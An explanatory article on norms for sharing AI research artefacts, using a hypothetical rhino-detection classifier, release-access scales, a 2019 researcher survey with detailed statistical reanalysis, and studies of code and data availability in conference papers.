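# Sharing norms in AI research: how much researchers think methods, code, training data and models should be released

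## What is there to share in AI research?

Sharing norms in artificial intelligence (AI) research are researchers' shared expectations about what they and their colleagues ought to release. A typical project produces a paper, computer programs, a collection of examples, and a finished system that has learned from those examples. Each is a research artefact, meaning anything a project produces that its makers could pass on. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues found in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that most researchers expect colleagues to explain their methods publicly, but far fewer think colleagues are obliged to release the finished system.

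The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, includes two conflicting aims, openness and caution. One of its principles is that AI research should "remain open and accessible to all". Another is that restricting access is prudent when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) compare the two in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. They suspect that people who disagree about sharing mostly differ in their beliefs about how bad misuse would be, whether holding work back would prevent it, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. Views on sharing also depend a good deal on which artefact someone has in mind.

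### One project, seven artefacts

Suppose a university group builds an image classifier, a program that takes a photograph and returns a label. This one sorts camera-trap pictures from a wildlife reserve and is unusually good at spotting rhinos at night. The group starts with 200,000 photographs that rangers have labelled by species. It writes a program that feeds them in batches to a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. After each batch, the program adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the network's labels closer to the rangers'. When the labels stop improving, the group stops adjusting the numbers and writes a paper.

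Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about seven artefacts, and the rhino group has all of them.

The *high-level description of methods* explains the main idea and approach, without the detail needed to rebuild the system. The rhino group might explain in three sentences that it started with a network that already recognises everyday objects, trained it further on camera-trap pictures, and artificially darkened some of the daytime ones. Readers would understand the idea and learn that it works, but a poacher could do little with that knowledge.

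The *detailed description of methods* gives a skilled reader enough information to try to rebuild the system, such as the number of layers in the network, the size of each adjustment during training and how the group cropped its pictures. The attempt can still fail if the description omits a setting that nobody thought worth mentioning. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying releases, accepts a technical report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce a model, and requires a fuller research paper only at its highest grade.

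The *algorithm* overlaps with both descriptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term as a set of rules or instructions by which an AI system processes data and performs tasks. In the example, it could be the darkening procedure, which sets which pictures to darken, by how much, and at what point in training. Someone outside the project can try the same procedure on X-rays. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents about "Algorithm(s)" without defining the term, so some may have thought of an idea and others of a program.

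*Results* are the measurements, such as the percentage of rhinos the classifier finds (94%) in night photographs that were not used to train it. Readers can use them to compare the system with its rivals and decide whether it deserves attention. To check the figure, they also need the test photographs, the scoring program, and either the trained network or the means to train another.

*Code* is the set of programs that train, run and evaluate the network. If the code runs, outside researchers do not have to guess the settings. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that code often will not run if it depends on software libraries that only the original organisation has.

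Sharing code appears to improve reproducibility, the ability of independent researchers to reach the same conclusions using what the original team shared. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate 30 highly cited AI studies, using the original materials where they could get them. They fully or partly reproduced 86% of the articles that came with code and data, against 33% of those that came with data only. Poorly documented data seemed to make replication harder, but poorly documented or incomplete code did not. The sample is small, and teams that share code may be more careful in other ways, so the gap probably overstates what the code alone contributes.

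*Training data* are the examples from which a model learns, here the labelled photographs. Anyone who has them can check them for mistakes, retrain the network, or train a quite different model. They are also the artefact most likely to involve other people's rights and safety. If the image files record each camera's location, anyone who downloads them can find out where the rhinos walk.

Researchers who study openness cannot always share their own data either. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) analyzes 56,800 papers, which its team could not repost without risking a breach of copyright. The team instead released the program that downloads and prepares the papers. Zhang and colleagues had promised their survey respondents privacy, so they published detailed breakdowns instead of individual responses.

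The *trained model*, or its *weights*, is the set of numbers the network has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the classifier without having the photographs or paying for the training. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. A conservation charity in another country could fine-tune it to recognise elephants. A poacher who had tapped into the reserve's cameras could run it immediately, or fine-tune it to recognise the rangers' trucks.

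The weights give a stranger little insight into how the group made them. The 94% figure might be inflated because some test photographs had slipped into the training set, a fault researchers call data contamination. A stranger would struggle to detect this without the training data. So the weights are the most useful artefact for using the system but a poor one for checking the science, and the reverse is true of the data.

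### Degrees of release

The group can also choose how to release each artefact. Whittlestone and Ovadya split the decision into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). For access to the model itself, Solaiman (2023) proposed a six-level scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The scale draws on releases of generative systems, which produce text, images or other content, between 2018 and 2022.

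| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Successive versions, with time in between to watch for harm | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or chat window in which to try the model | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
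| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Hosted and API access are forms of structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service and never receive its weights. (An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another.) The rhino group could run a website where rangers log in, upload a picture and get a label back. The group could then see what each user requested, cap the number of requests and close suspicious accounts.

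It could also offer a gated download and send the weights only to reserves it had approved. Solaiman considers this a real but unreliable barrier, since the developer cannot see whether an approved user passes the file on. A plan to start with hosting can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

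Staged release doesn't quite fit the scale, because it describes when something is released, while the other levels describe what outsiders get. OpenAI initially held back GPT-2, a text generator, partly because it feared misuse. It released the model in stages and eventually made the full version available to download.

The most important step is from offering a model as a service to letting people download it, because nobody can reverse it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the developer then permanently loses abilities such as detecting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, and withdrawing the model. Users benefit, however, because no provider can change or retire the copy they depend on.

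A released model may still be too expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues found that in early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model whose weights Meta had released, required at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of at least $200,000, not including servers. The rhino classifier, by contrast, would run on a laptop. Being able to download a model therefore does not always mean being able to run it, whether for a student who wants to study it or a criminal who wants to misuse it.

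*The Model Openness Framework* measures something other than access, namely how complete a release is. It names 17 components and sorts releases into three classes:

- **Open Model**: the network's design, the final weights, results and basic documentation. Outsiders can study the model and build on it, but cannot fully reproduce it.
- **Open Tooling**: all of that plus the code and the evaluation data, so that outsiders can test the developer's claims.
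- **Open Science**: all of that plus the training data, a detailed research paper and snapshots of the weights from during training.

Every required component must carry a licence that lets people use, change and pass it on freely, except the raw training data, which may be released under any licence or none. A model does not qualify for any class if its developer posts the weights but forbids certain uses, as Meta did with Llama 2. On Solaiman's scale, the same model would count as downloadable, near the open end. Much of the argument about whether a model is "really open" comes from mixing these two standards. "Open-weight model" is a safer term because it means that anyone can download the weights, whether or not the code and training data are available.

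### Norms, practice and rules

If the rhino group's colleagues think it ought to publish its code, that is a sharing norm. If the group posts half of the code and never releases the rest, that is its practice. If a conference rejects papers submitted without code, that is a formal rule. Each can change without the others, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

In 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya wrote that the field had strong norms of openness, but that few researchers or labs always published a system that others could run. Researchers often left out the models, data and source code needed for a straightforward replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons. By about that time, many leading conferences had begun to demand code and data. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, first required authors to submit a statement of their work's impact on society.

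The classic account of norms in science is *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942), by the American sociologist Robert Merton. He held that the norms were unwritten but could be inferred from scientists' habits, their writings about science, and their indignation when someone broke a norm. For example, Henry Cavendish kept important discoveries to himself, and Merton quotes Aldous Huxley's verdict that such a man is "selfish and anti-social". Merton treats the insult as evidence that people thought Cavendish owed them his results. On this view, a norm can exist even if scientists often break it. Gobatie (1985), in *Mertons' normative structure and the contemporary scientific enterprise*, objected that Merton used "norm" ambiguously, sometimes for what scientists do and sometimes for what they should do. The distinction matters in AI too, where a survey of opinions and a count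 of public code repositories can give quite different pictures.

### Where the field's openness came from

Merton called one of his four norms "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Under this norm, scientific findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition, so secrecy is its opposite. Recognition depends on publication, so both ambition and duty give scientists reason to publish. Merton saw that patents conflict with this norm, and noted that some scientists, including Einstein, took out patents to make sure the public could use their work.

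Merton was writing about findings, however. In 1942 there was nothing much like a file of model weights, which is both a research result and a working product. One cannot tell from his essay whether his norm covers such a file.

In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, the early fights over openness were about access to papers. The leading journal around 2000 was *Machine Learning*, published by the Dutch firm Kluwer. A yearly subscription cost institutions $1,050 and individuals $120. In 2000, Leslie Kaelbling of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded a free online rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). The next year, forty members of the older journal's editorial board resigned in a public letter, which Jordan (2001) circulated as *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. They made up about two-thirds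 of the board, according to a newspaper article that JMLR reproduces in its history. The signatories wanted journals to provide immediate and universal access "at a cost that excludes no one". They also noted that authors earned nothing from the subscriptions.

The letter also covered self-posting. Authors in the new journal kept their copyright and could put their papers on their own web pages, which Kluwer had forbidden. Kluwer began to allow such posting within days of the resignations. In a message that Harnad (2001) passed on, Kaelbling wrote that she probably would not have started the journal if Kluwer had allowed this all along. Self-posting later became the habit of posting preprints, papers that authors put online without waiting for a journal, usually on the server arXiv. By 2015 the editors of JMLR were raising the idea of a journal connected to arXiv.

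The norm got its most public test in 2018, when the publisher Springer Nature planned a subscription journal called *Nature Machine Intelligence*. On 28 April, researchers posted a pledge not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. The pledge soon had more than 1,600 signatures, including that of Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, as Asian Scientist reported. By 15 May, about 3,000 people had signed, mostly academic computer scientists, according to a *Science* report excerpted in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018).

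The journal still opened in January 2019. *Launch of Nature Machine Intelligence* (Petrowicz, 2019), written for the publisher, presented it as a leader in transparency because it had joined a trial that let authors attach executable code to their articles. Readers needed a subscription to open those articles. The 2001 letter had asked for free articles and did not mention code.

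## Which artefacts do researchers say must be shared?

Researchers feel a strong duty to describe their work and a weaker one to release what they built. The best evidence comes from a survey by Zhang and colleagues, who asked people publishing at the field's main conferences how openly researchers should share each of the seven artefacts. For the high-level description of methods, 84% chose the strictest answer, "must be shared every time", compared with 22% for the trained model. But about half the people who rated the trained model thought that researchers must always release it or need a very strong reason not to, so the survey gives little support to the claim that the field is relaxed about withholding models.

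### How the survey worked

Zhang and colleagues ran the survey from 16 September to 13 October 2019. They emailed 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), then the two largest general conferences in the field. These researchers had either published there in 2018, or published there in 2015 and taken part in a survey in 2016. The questionnaire took a median of 17 minutes, and 524 people (17%) completed at least part of it. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card, which gave people with no particular interest in AI governance a reason to reply.

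The sharing question asked for each person's "view toward publicly sharing the following aspects of research", for instance at conferences, in journals or online. Each person saw three of the seven artefacts, picked at random, and gave each one of six answers:

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | "It doesn't matter" |
| 1 | The choice is "completely up to the researchers" |
| 2 | Sharing is "preferred" but "not paramount" |
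| 3 | Sharing is something researchers are "encouraged" to do |
| 4 | "Researchers need a very strong reason not to share" |
| 5 | The artefact "must be shared every time" |

Showing each person only three of the seven artefacts keeps the questionnaire short but produces fewer ratings per artefact. Between 143 and 174 people rated each one. The seven counts add up to 1,119 ratings, or three each from about 373 people. The sharing results therefore come from roughly 12% of the people invited, not from all 524 survey respondents.

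The scale runs from indifference to obligation, with no option for "researchers should keep this back". Someone who thought it reckless to publish the weights of a particular system had to pick 0 or 1, which sound indifferent, or 4, which at least allows for exceptions. The question also didn't name a system, so respondents probably had their own kind of work in mind. The answers therefore measure how strongly people feel a duty to share in ordinary cases, but don't show how many also believe in a duty to withhold.

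The order of the questions might also have affected the answers. Respondents had already answered questions about AI safety, autonomous weapons and whether institutions should review work for harm before publishing it (59% said they should). Those questions could have made some people more cautious, in which case the true support for sharing was a little higher than the figures below.

### The seven artefacts in order

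| Artefact | Mean score | Standard error | People who rated it | Chose 5 ("must") | Chose 4 ("very strong reason") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 0.04 | 172 | 84% | 11% |
| Results | 4.63 | 0.06 | 174 | 74% | 19% |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 0.06 | 161 | 66% | 21% |
| Algorithm | 4.30 | 0.07 | 153 | not charted | not charted |
| Code | 3.74 | 0.08 | 143 | 27% | 31% |
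| Training data | 3.54 | 0.08 | 173 | 16% | 40% |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 0.10 | 143 | 22% | 31% |

The standard error measures how much a mean typically differs from the true mean because of chance in who answered. As a rule of thumb, the true mean lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time. For the trained model, that range is 3.26 to 3.66.

The largest drop in the table is between the algorithm and the code, at 0.56 points, or about five standard errors of the difference. The items above that drop can go into a paper as words, numbers or pseudocode (a program written out for human readers), while those below it are files that somebody else could run or reuse. These respondents mostly treated findings as owed to everyone, in line with Merton's norm of common ownership, and products as things they ought to share unless there was a good reason not to.

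The survey did not define "algorithm". The mean score for sharing the algorithm is much closer to the mean for the detailed description (0.22 points away) than to the mean for the code (0.56), which suggests that most respondents took the word to mean an idea, not a program. Only the mean is available for the algorithm because the chart of individual answers omits it.

The order of code, training data and the trained model is uncertain. Code scores 0.28 higher than the trained model, about 2.2 standard errors, so the difference is probably real. Training data and the trained model are only 0.08 apart, too close for the survey to separate. Fewer people said that training data must always be public (16%) than said so of the trained model (22%), although Zhang and colleagues describe the trained model as the low end. The six-point gap could also be due to chance. It is safer to treat code, data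 and models as one group, with code perhaps slightly ahead.

This pattern is odd if the purpose of sharing is to let others check the work. Three-quarters of the people asked about results said that researchers must publish them every time, but only about a quarter of those asked about code said the same. The rhino group from the earlier example would meet most of these people's strictest demands by writing a good paper and reporting its 94%, even if nobody else could test the figure. Zhang and colleagues make the same point more mildly, noting that support declines for artefacts that are essential for replication. Gundersen and colleagues found that replication attempts went far better when the original team had supplied its code.

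Two-thirds of respondents said that a detailed description of the methods must be shared. One argument for this is that a skilled reader can check the work by rebuilding the system from the description, which tests the idea more independently than rerunning the original program. In practice, though, descriptions leave things out, and rebuilding a large system from one can take as much work as building it the first time.

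### What a mean between 3 and 4 says

On this scale, 3 means "researchers are encouraged to share" and 4 means "researchers need a very strong reason not to share". The mean for code is 3.74, which is closer to 4, while the means for training data and the trained model are about halfway between 3 and 4.

Out of every 100 people asked about training data, 16 gave it a 5, 40 a 4, 29 a 3, nine a 2 and five a 1. (These add up to 99 because of rounding.) Multiplying each score by the number of people who chose it gives 80 + 160 + 87 + 18 + 5 = 350, and dividing by 99 gives a mean of 3.54.

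Averaging the six answers treats them as evenly spaced, which is a stretch. The step from "encouraged" (3) to "need a very strong reason" (4) changes who has to justify themselves. Under a 3, the rhino group could keep its weights private without explanation, but under a 4 it would have to give a good reason. The step from 0 to 1 hardly changes anything, and it isn't obvious that "it doesn't matter" should rank below "completely up to the researchers". Few people chose either, so this has little effect on the means.

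Adding up the top two answers is more useful. On that count, 58% wanted at least a very strong reason for withholding code, 56% for withholding training data and 53% for withholding the trained model. The figures for the three kinds of description and results run from 87% to 95%. Only 143 people rated the trained model, so the 53% has a margin of about eight points either way and supports no claim more precise than "about half".

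Zhang and colleagues summarise the views on code, data and models as "encouraged but not required". "Not required" is accurate, but "encouraged" understates the support for sharing. Only 27% to 34% of people chose "encouraged" for these three artefacts, and more chose a stronger answer. Support for sharing trained models can look weak or strong depending on which figure is reported, since 78% of researchers did not say a model must always be public, but 80% thought researchers should at least be encouraged to publish it.

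The means also don't show how much people disagreed. Nearly everyone gave the high-level description a 4 or a 5, but answers for the trained model covered the whole scale. Besides the 22% who said "must", 11% said that release was preferable but not paramount, 8% left it entirely to the researchers, and 1% said it didn't matter. For training data, the answers were clustered more closely around 4. People may have wanted a strong default for data but hesitated to say "every time" because they could easily think of legitimate exceptions, such as patients' privacy or somebody else's copyright. They seem to have agreed less about the default for models. The survey did not collect reasons, so this is a guess from the distribution of answers.

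### Did industry researchers want less sharing?

Zhang and colleagues report no significant differences between researchers in academia and industry, but the means in their supplementary tables look less alike than that suggests. The table below gives these means and the means by region of first degree.

| Artefact | Academia | Industry | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description | 4.81 | 4.80 | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.81 |
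| Results | 4.63 | 4.65 | 4.59 | 4.85 | 4.58 |
| Detailed description | 4.47 | 4.53 | 4.45 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| Algorithm | 4.35 | 4.06 | 4.25 | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| Code | 3.77 | 3.61 | 3.92 | 3.94 | 3.40 |
| Training data | 3.60 | 3.28 | 3.61 | 3.67 | 3.45 |
| Trained model | 3.54 | 3.05 | 4.04 | 3.29 | 3.16 |

On the trained model, 107 academics averaged 3.54 (standard error 0.12) and 42 industry researchers averaged 3.05 (standard error 0.20). The gap is 0.49 points. To get the standard error of a gap, one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root:

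√(0.12² + 0.20²) = √0.0544 ≈ 0.23

The gap is therefore 0.49 / 0.23 ≈ 2.1 standard errors. Taken alone, it just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96, which chance would exceed about one time in twenty if there were no real difference.

But this gap is one of seven, one for each artefact. If academics and industry researchers really agreed on all seven, there would still be about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of at least one gap passing the bar by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the one-in-twenty risk by seven, which raises the bar to about 2.7 standard errors, so a gap of 2.1 fails. Zhang and colleagues use the Holm method in many of their other analyses, and it is just as strict with the largest gap in a set. Their statement is therefore compatible with the half-point gap.

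The comparison could easily have missed a real and fairly large disagreement between university and industry researchers. It included so few industry researchers that the gap would have had to reach about 0.63 points to meet the corrected threshold for significance. The two groups also overlap, since some people hold both a university post and a company job. Of the people surveyed, 143 rated the trained model, but the group sizes add up to 149, so at least six people were counted in both. This overlap makes the groups look slightly more alike than they would if everyone had only one employer.

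Industry and academia are level on results and on both descriptions of methods. On the algorithm, code, data and model, industry is lower every time, by 0.32 points on average. Grouping those four after seeing the numbers produces a hypothesis, not a test of one. Still, one would expect this pattern if industry researchers shared the academic norm of publishing findings but were less keen to give away assets, and it would be surprising if a larger survey found no such difference.

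### Where respondents took their first degree

The largest gap in the table is between people who took their first degree in Asia and those who took it in North America. On the trained model, 45 people with Asian degrees averaged 4.04 (standard error 0.15), and 34 with North American degrees averaged 3.16 (standard error 0.18). The average answer among those with Asian degrees was that researchers need a very strong reason not to release a model, while the average among those with North American degrees was only a little stronger than encouragement.

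The gap is 4.04 − 3.16 = 0.88 points, with a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.23. It is about 3.8 standard errors from zero, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.3 points.

The correction for multiple comparisons should be stricter here, because nobody had singled out this pair in advance. Zhang and colleagues give means for academia and industry, for the United States and China, and for three regions, which form three pairs. That makes five comparisons for each of seven artefacts, or 35 in total. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent (they aren't quite, since most of the North Americans are also in the US group), the chance of at least one false positive would be about 83%. Dividing the one-in-twenty risk by 35 raises the threshold to about 3.2 standard errors. The gap between Asia and North America still exceeds it. The gap between Asia and Europe,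 0.75 points or 3.0 standard errors, is just below it, and the other gaps are well below.

The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In a group of 34, one person switching from 5 to 0 would lower the mean by 0.15 points. Chance also tends to exaggerate gaps that stand out from a long list, so a repeat survey would more likely find a gap smaller than 0.88 than a larger one.

Most of the Asian effect comes from people educated in Asia outside China, if the people with Chinese first degrees who rated the trained model are among the 45 in the Asian group. There were only 18 of them, and they averaged 3.67, so the other 27 must have averaged about 4.29 to bring the whole group up to 4.04. The Chinese-educated average was only 1.2 standard errors above the 3.25 average of the 30 people with American degrees.

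The 4.04 average is for people who took their first degree in Asia, many of whom must have been working in North America or Europe when they answered. Among all respondents, 39% had taken their first degree in Asia but only 12% worked there, so the average is not a finding about laboratories in Asia. The difference could come from how these researchers were taught, the sort of job they went on to, or having once relied on models that richer groups had released. The published averages do not adjust for any of this.

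The regional split is weaker for code. Respondents with North American degrees averaged 3.40, compared with 3.92 for those with Asian degrees and 3.94 for those with European degrees. Each gap is a little over two standard errors, and neither is significant after the correction. For the high-level description, the three regional means are within 0.08 points of each other, but they have little room to differ because a mean of 4.8 is close to the top of the scale.

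Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people wanted less sharing if they were more familiar with AI safety research or more strongly wanted the field to prioritise it. They averaged each person's three sharing scores and found no relation with either measure among the 256 people analysed. The average score fell by 0.04 points (standard error 0.03) for each unit of familiarity and rose by 0.02 points (standard error 0.04) for each unit of support for prioritising safety. Both measures were associated with support for review before publication.

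This test averages each person's answers about the three artefacts they saw, so someone who wanted every method published and every model withheld could get the same score as someone who felt lukewarm about sharing anything. If concern about safety lowers support specifically for releasing models, this analysis would probably miss it.

### Who answered, and when

Men made up 91% of respondents. Zhang and colleagues also looked up a random sample of 446 researchers who did not reply, and 89% of them were men, so the imbalance mostly reflects the field. Men gave lower importance scores than other respondents to all the AI governance problems, and they may also differ on sharing. The sharing answers are not broken down by gender, but a breakdown would not have told us much, since only about 13 of the people who rated the trained model would have been anything other than men.

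Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in academia (80% against 68%) and to be studying for a doctorate (33% against 20%). If academics score the trained model 0.49 points higher than industry researchers, moving 12% of the sample from academia to industry to correct for the excess of academics would lower the overall mean by about 0.06 points, which would not change any conclusion here.

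The choice of conferences is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors, and they say that their sample may lean towards theoretical work and may miss industry researchers who build products. A researcher who proves theorems about learning has no trained model to release, and so gives up nothing by saying that others should release theirs. Researchers inside companies face that decision most often, and they are the people this survey is most likely to miss.

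The survey also dates from autumn 2019, before large language models were products. OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, and ChatGPT was three years away. In a 2022 summary, Zhang and colleagues warned that the survey captured views at one moment while norms kept changing. For most respondents, a "trained model" would have meant something like the rhino classifier, a file that took a university group a few days of computing to produce and could do one job. Today the term can mean a general-purpose system that a company spent a great deal of money to train and that other people could use for many purposes, good and bad.

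Support for releasing trained models could have risen or fallen since the survey. Fear of misuse and commercial rivalry have both grown, which should reduce support, but far more researchers now build on models that others have released, which should increase it. The 22% figure for trained models is the one most often worth quoting, but it is also the most out of date. The figures for descriptions and results are probably less dated, because those words still mean much the same thing.

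These are opinions about what should be shared, and they don't show what researchers release. *Position* (2026), a study of papers accepted at five leading conferences, found that the share with public code fell at all five in 2025, and that the decline had begun in 2023 at two of them. The share with public weights fell less sharply.

### Newer surveys

No later survey appears to have repeated the question for each artefact. Surveys of AI researchers have become larger and more frequent, but they mostly ask about other things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reviews several. One asked 2,778 researchers for forecasts, including the probability of human extinction. Another asked 475 members of a professional association about the direction of the field, and a third grouped 2,352 scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits.

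The closest thing to an update of the 2019 survey is the one that O'Donovan and colleagues ran themselves from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI preprints since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men, both similar to the 2019 sample. The response rate was 7.6%, less than half that of the earlier survey.

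In 2024, most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source". The 22% who said in 2019 that researchers must always share the trained model were endorsing a much stricter standard. Someone can agree that models should be open-source while accepting plenty of exceptions, and that person would have answered 3 or 4 in 2019. It is therefore fairer to compare the 2024 majority with the 53% who chose 4 or 5 in 2019, or the 80% who chose at least 3, and it is unsurprising next to those figures. People also tend to agree with questionnaire statements, whatever the statement.

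O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "open-source" undefined because they knew researchers disagree about what it means for AI. Some respondents will have thought of downloadable weights, and others of weights, code and training data together. "Advanced" is equally vague. The result shows that most respondents still favoured openness after ChatGPT's release, in a sample more than ten times the size of the one behind the 2019 sharing results. It does not show which artefacts they had in mind, or how strong a reason they would accept for withholding them.

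The same survey suggests a motive for favouring openness that has little to do with checking results. A majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. For people who think that, open models may matter mainly because they let universities do research without a company's permission. Secrecy seems to bother many researchers, but it is rarely their main worry. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what worried them most about AI, only 0.6% of answers were about a lack of clarity over how developers make or use models, while 10.6% were about malicious use.

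The newer survey asked about consent for the use of training data. Only one respondent in four thought that companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images, while 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission first. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the full report on the survey, lists greater care for training data among its main findings. These answers are about collecting data rather than releasing them, but a researcher who thinks that photographers should have a say before a company trains on their pictures can hardly insist that every research group post its whole collection online. Training data had the fewest "must" answers of any artefact charted in 2019, and the later answers give no reason to expect more now.

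## What do published papers actually share?

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that 69% of the experimental papers at five leading AI conferences claimed to provide their code in 2024, up from 13% in 2014. This suggests that researchers share more than they feel obliged to, since only 27% of those surveyed in 2019 thought that code must always be public. But the criteria are generous. A dead link counts as code, and a paper that uses somebody else's public dataset counts as having open data, even if its authors keep their own data private.

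### Ten years of conference papers

The five conferences are NeurIPS, ICML, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and two older general AI meetings, AAAI and IJCAI. Together they published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The 56,800 papers from 2014 through 2024 were far too many to read by hand, so the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to answer the same questions about each paper and quote the passage behind each answer. The percentages below cover only the papers that reported experiments, about 92% of the total.

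| Experimental papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 13% | 69% |
| An open dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| An open dataset but no code | 57% | 27% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |

Most of the change came from code, because using a public dataset was already normal in 2014. The team also looked for five things that authors only need to write down: pseudocode, the split between training and test data, the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings. The share of papers covering at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%, though only 1.7% covered all seven in 2024.

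An earlier hand count found a similarly low starting point. Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, looked for 16 items in 400 AAAI and IJCAI papers from 2013 to 2016, 325 of them experimental. No paper had every item, and 49% shared data. In a post for Meta AI (2019), Joelle Pineau, who helped introduce the NeurIPS checklist described below, put the share with code at 6%. When the team behind the larger study rechecked the 325 papers under its own definition, it found code in 29 (9%).

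To test the language model's answers, the team labelled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand. The reported error rates imply that the model classified 81 of these papers as sharing code, of which 72 did, and missed two others that did. It therefore overcounted by about 9%. If it overcounted the 2024 papers by the same proportion, the true figure for that year is closer to 63% than 69%, which hardly affects the trend.

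### Dead links and borrowed data

A more serious problem is that the newer study accepts any clear statement that code is available. Gundersen and Kjensmo had checked that links to code worked, but the language model could not open them. A link to a repository (an online folder of code) counts, as does a supplementary file or an anonymous link set up for reviewers. Promises to release code later or send it on request do not count. Incomplete code counts the same as complete code.

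Anonymous links are especially unreliable because they often expire after the review. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined 104 papers on using language models to confirm security flaws in software. In August 2026, outsiders could reach the main artefact for 59 of them, or 57%. Two anonymous repositories were online at the first check but gone when the researchers returned to download them. A third was a copy of another project's benchmark. The 57% is weak evidence about the field as a whole because it comes from one small speciality, but any paper's anonymous link could disappear in the same way.

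Other counts for 2024 are much lower. *Paper2Code* (2025) searched the abstracts of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for links to GitHub, the most popular site for hosting code, and found them in 19.5%. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) collected 3,474 repositories linked from papers at the same three conferences, which published 8,905 main-track papers in 2024. That is about 39 repositories for every 100 papers.

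The three figures differ largely because each study looked in a different place. Abstracts have little room for links, and a search for repositories misses code that authors upload as supplementary files. The 69% figure is a fair estimate of the share of papers that claim to provide code, but it is too high for the share whose code a stranger could download and run today.

Public code can still be of limited use. According to *Position*, some authors release the weights and the code that runs the finished model, but not the code that trained it. Public code may also omit tricks that raised the published score, such as ensembling (combining the predictions of several models). Many repositories lack a licence file, so it is unclear whether anyone may reuse the code. NeurIPS asks authors to include one, yet a smaller share of its repositories had a licence than at either of the other two conferences.

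Users do report trouble reproducing results. *ReproRepo* (2026) searched the public complaint pages of repositories from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. Of 12,686 papers, 1,149 (9%) had at least one complaint about reproducibility, with 7,553 complaints in total. A lack of complaints doesn't show that a paper's code works, because a few heavily used repositories attracted many of the complaints and nobody may have seriously tried to use most of the rest.

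The 91% figure for open datasets includes any paper that uses at least one well-known public collection, such as CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. The rhino group could keep all 200,000 of its photographs private and still be counted if it also tested its classifier on CIFAR-10. The figure mainly measures how much the field relies on shared test material. It cannot show how many researchers released training data they had collected themselves, which is what the 2019 survey asked about.

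### Why code matters for checking

The best-known evidence that shared code helps replication is a study by Gundersen and colleagues. They took the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, leaving 22. Seven of these came with both code and data, and the other 15 with data only. The team spent up to 40 working hours on each paper and did not contact the original authors, because they reasoned that the documentation should be enough.

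| Outcome | Code and data | Data only |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 5 | 1 |
| Partial success | 1 | 4 |
| Failure | 1 | 5 |
| No result | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 15 |

The 86% and 33% success rates include both full and partial successes (6 of 7 with code and 5 of 15 without). If code made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time. The gap is wider for full successes alone (5 of 7 with code and 1 of 15 without), and would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

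The standard for "success" here is modest. The team finished every experiment in only three of the 22 papers, so a full success generally means that the experiments it finished supported the original conclusions. A partial success needed only one matching experiment.

The team's obstacles explain why a written description often isn't enough. Twelve of the 22 papers described the implementation ambiguously. In five, the dataset the team found online did not match the one in the paper, and the team reproduced none of them. Two groups had shared their code only as compiled programs, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. The team treated these as papers without code and could not reproduce either.

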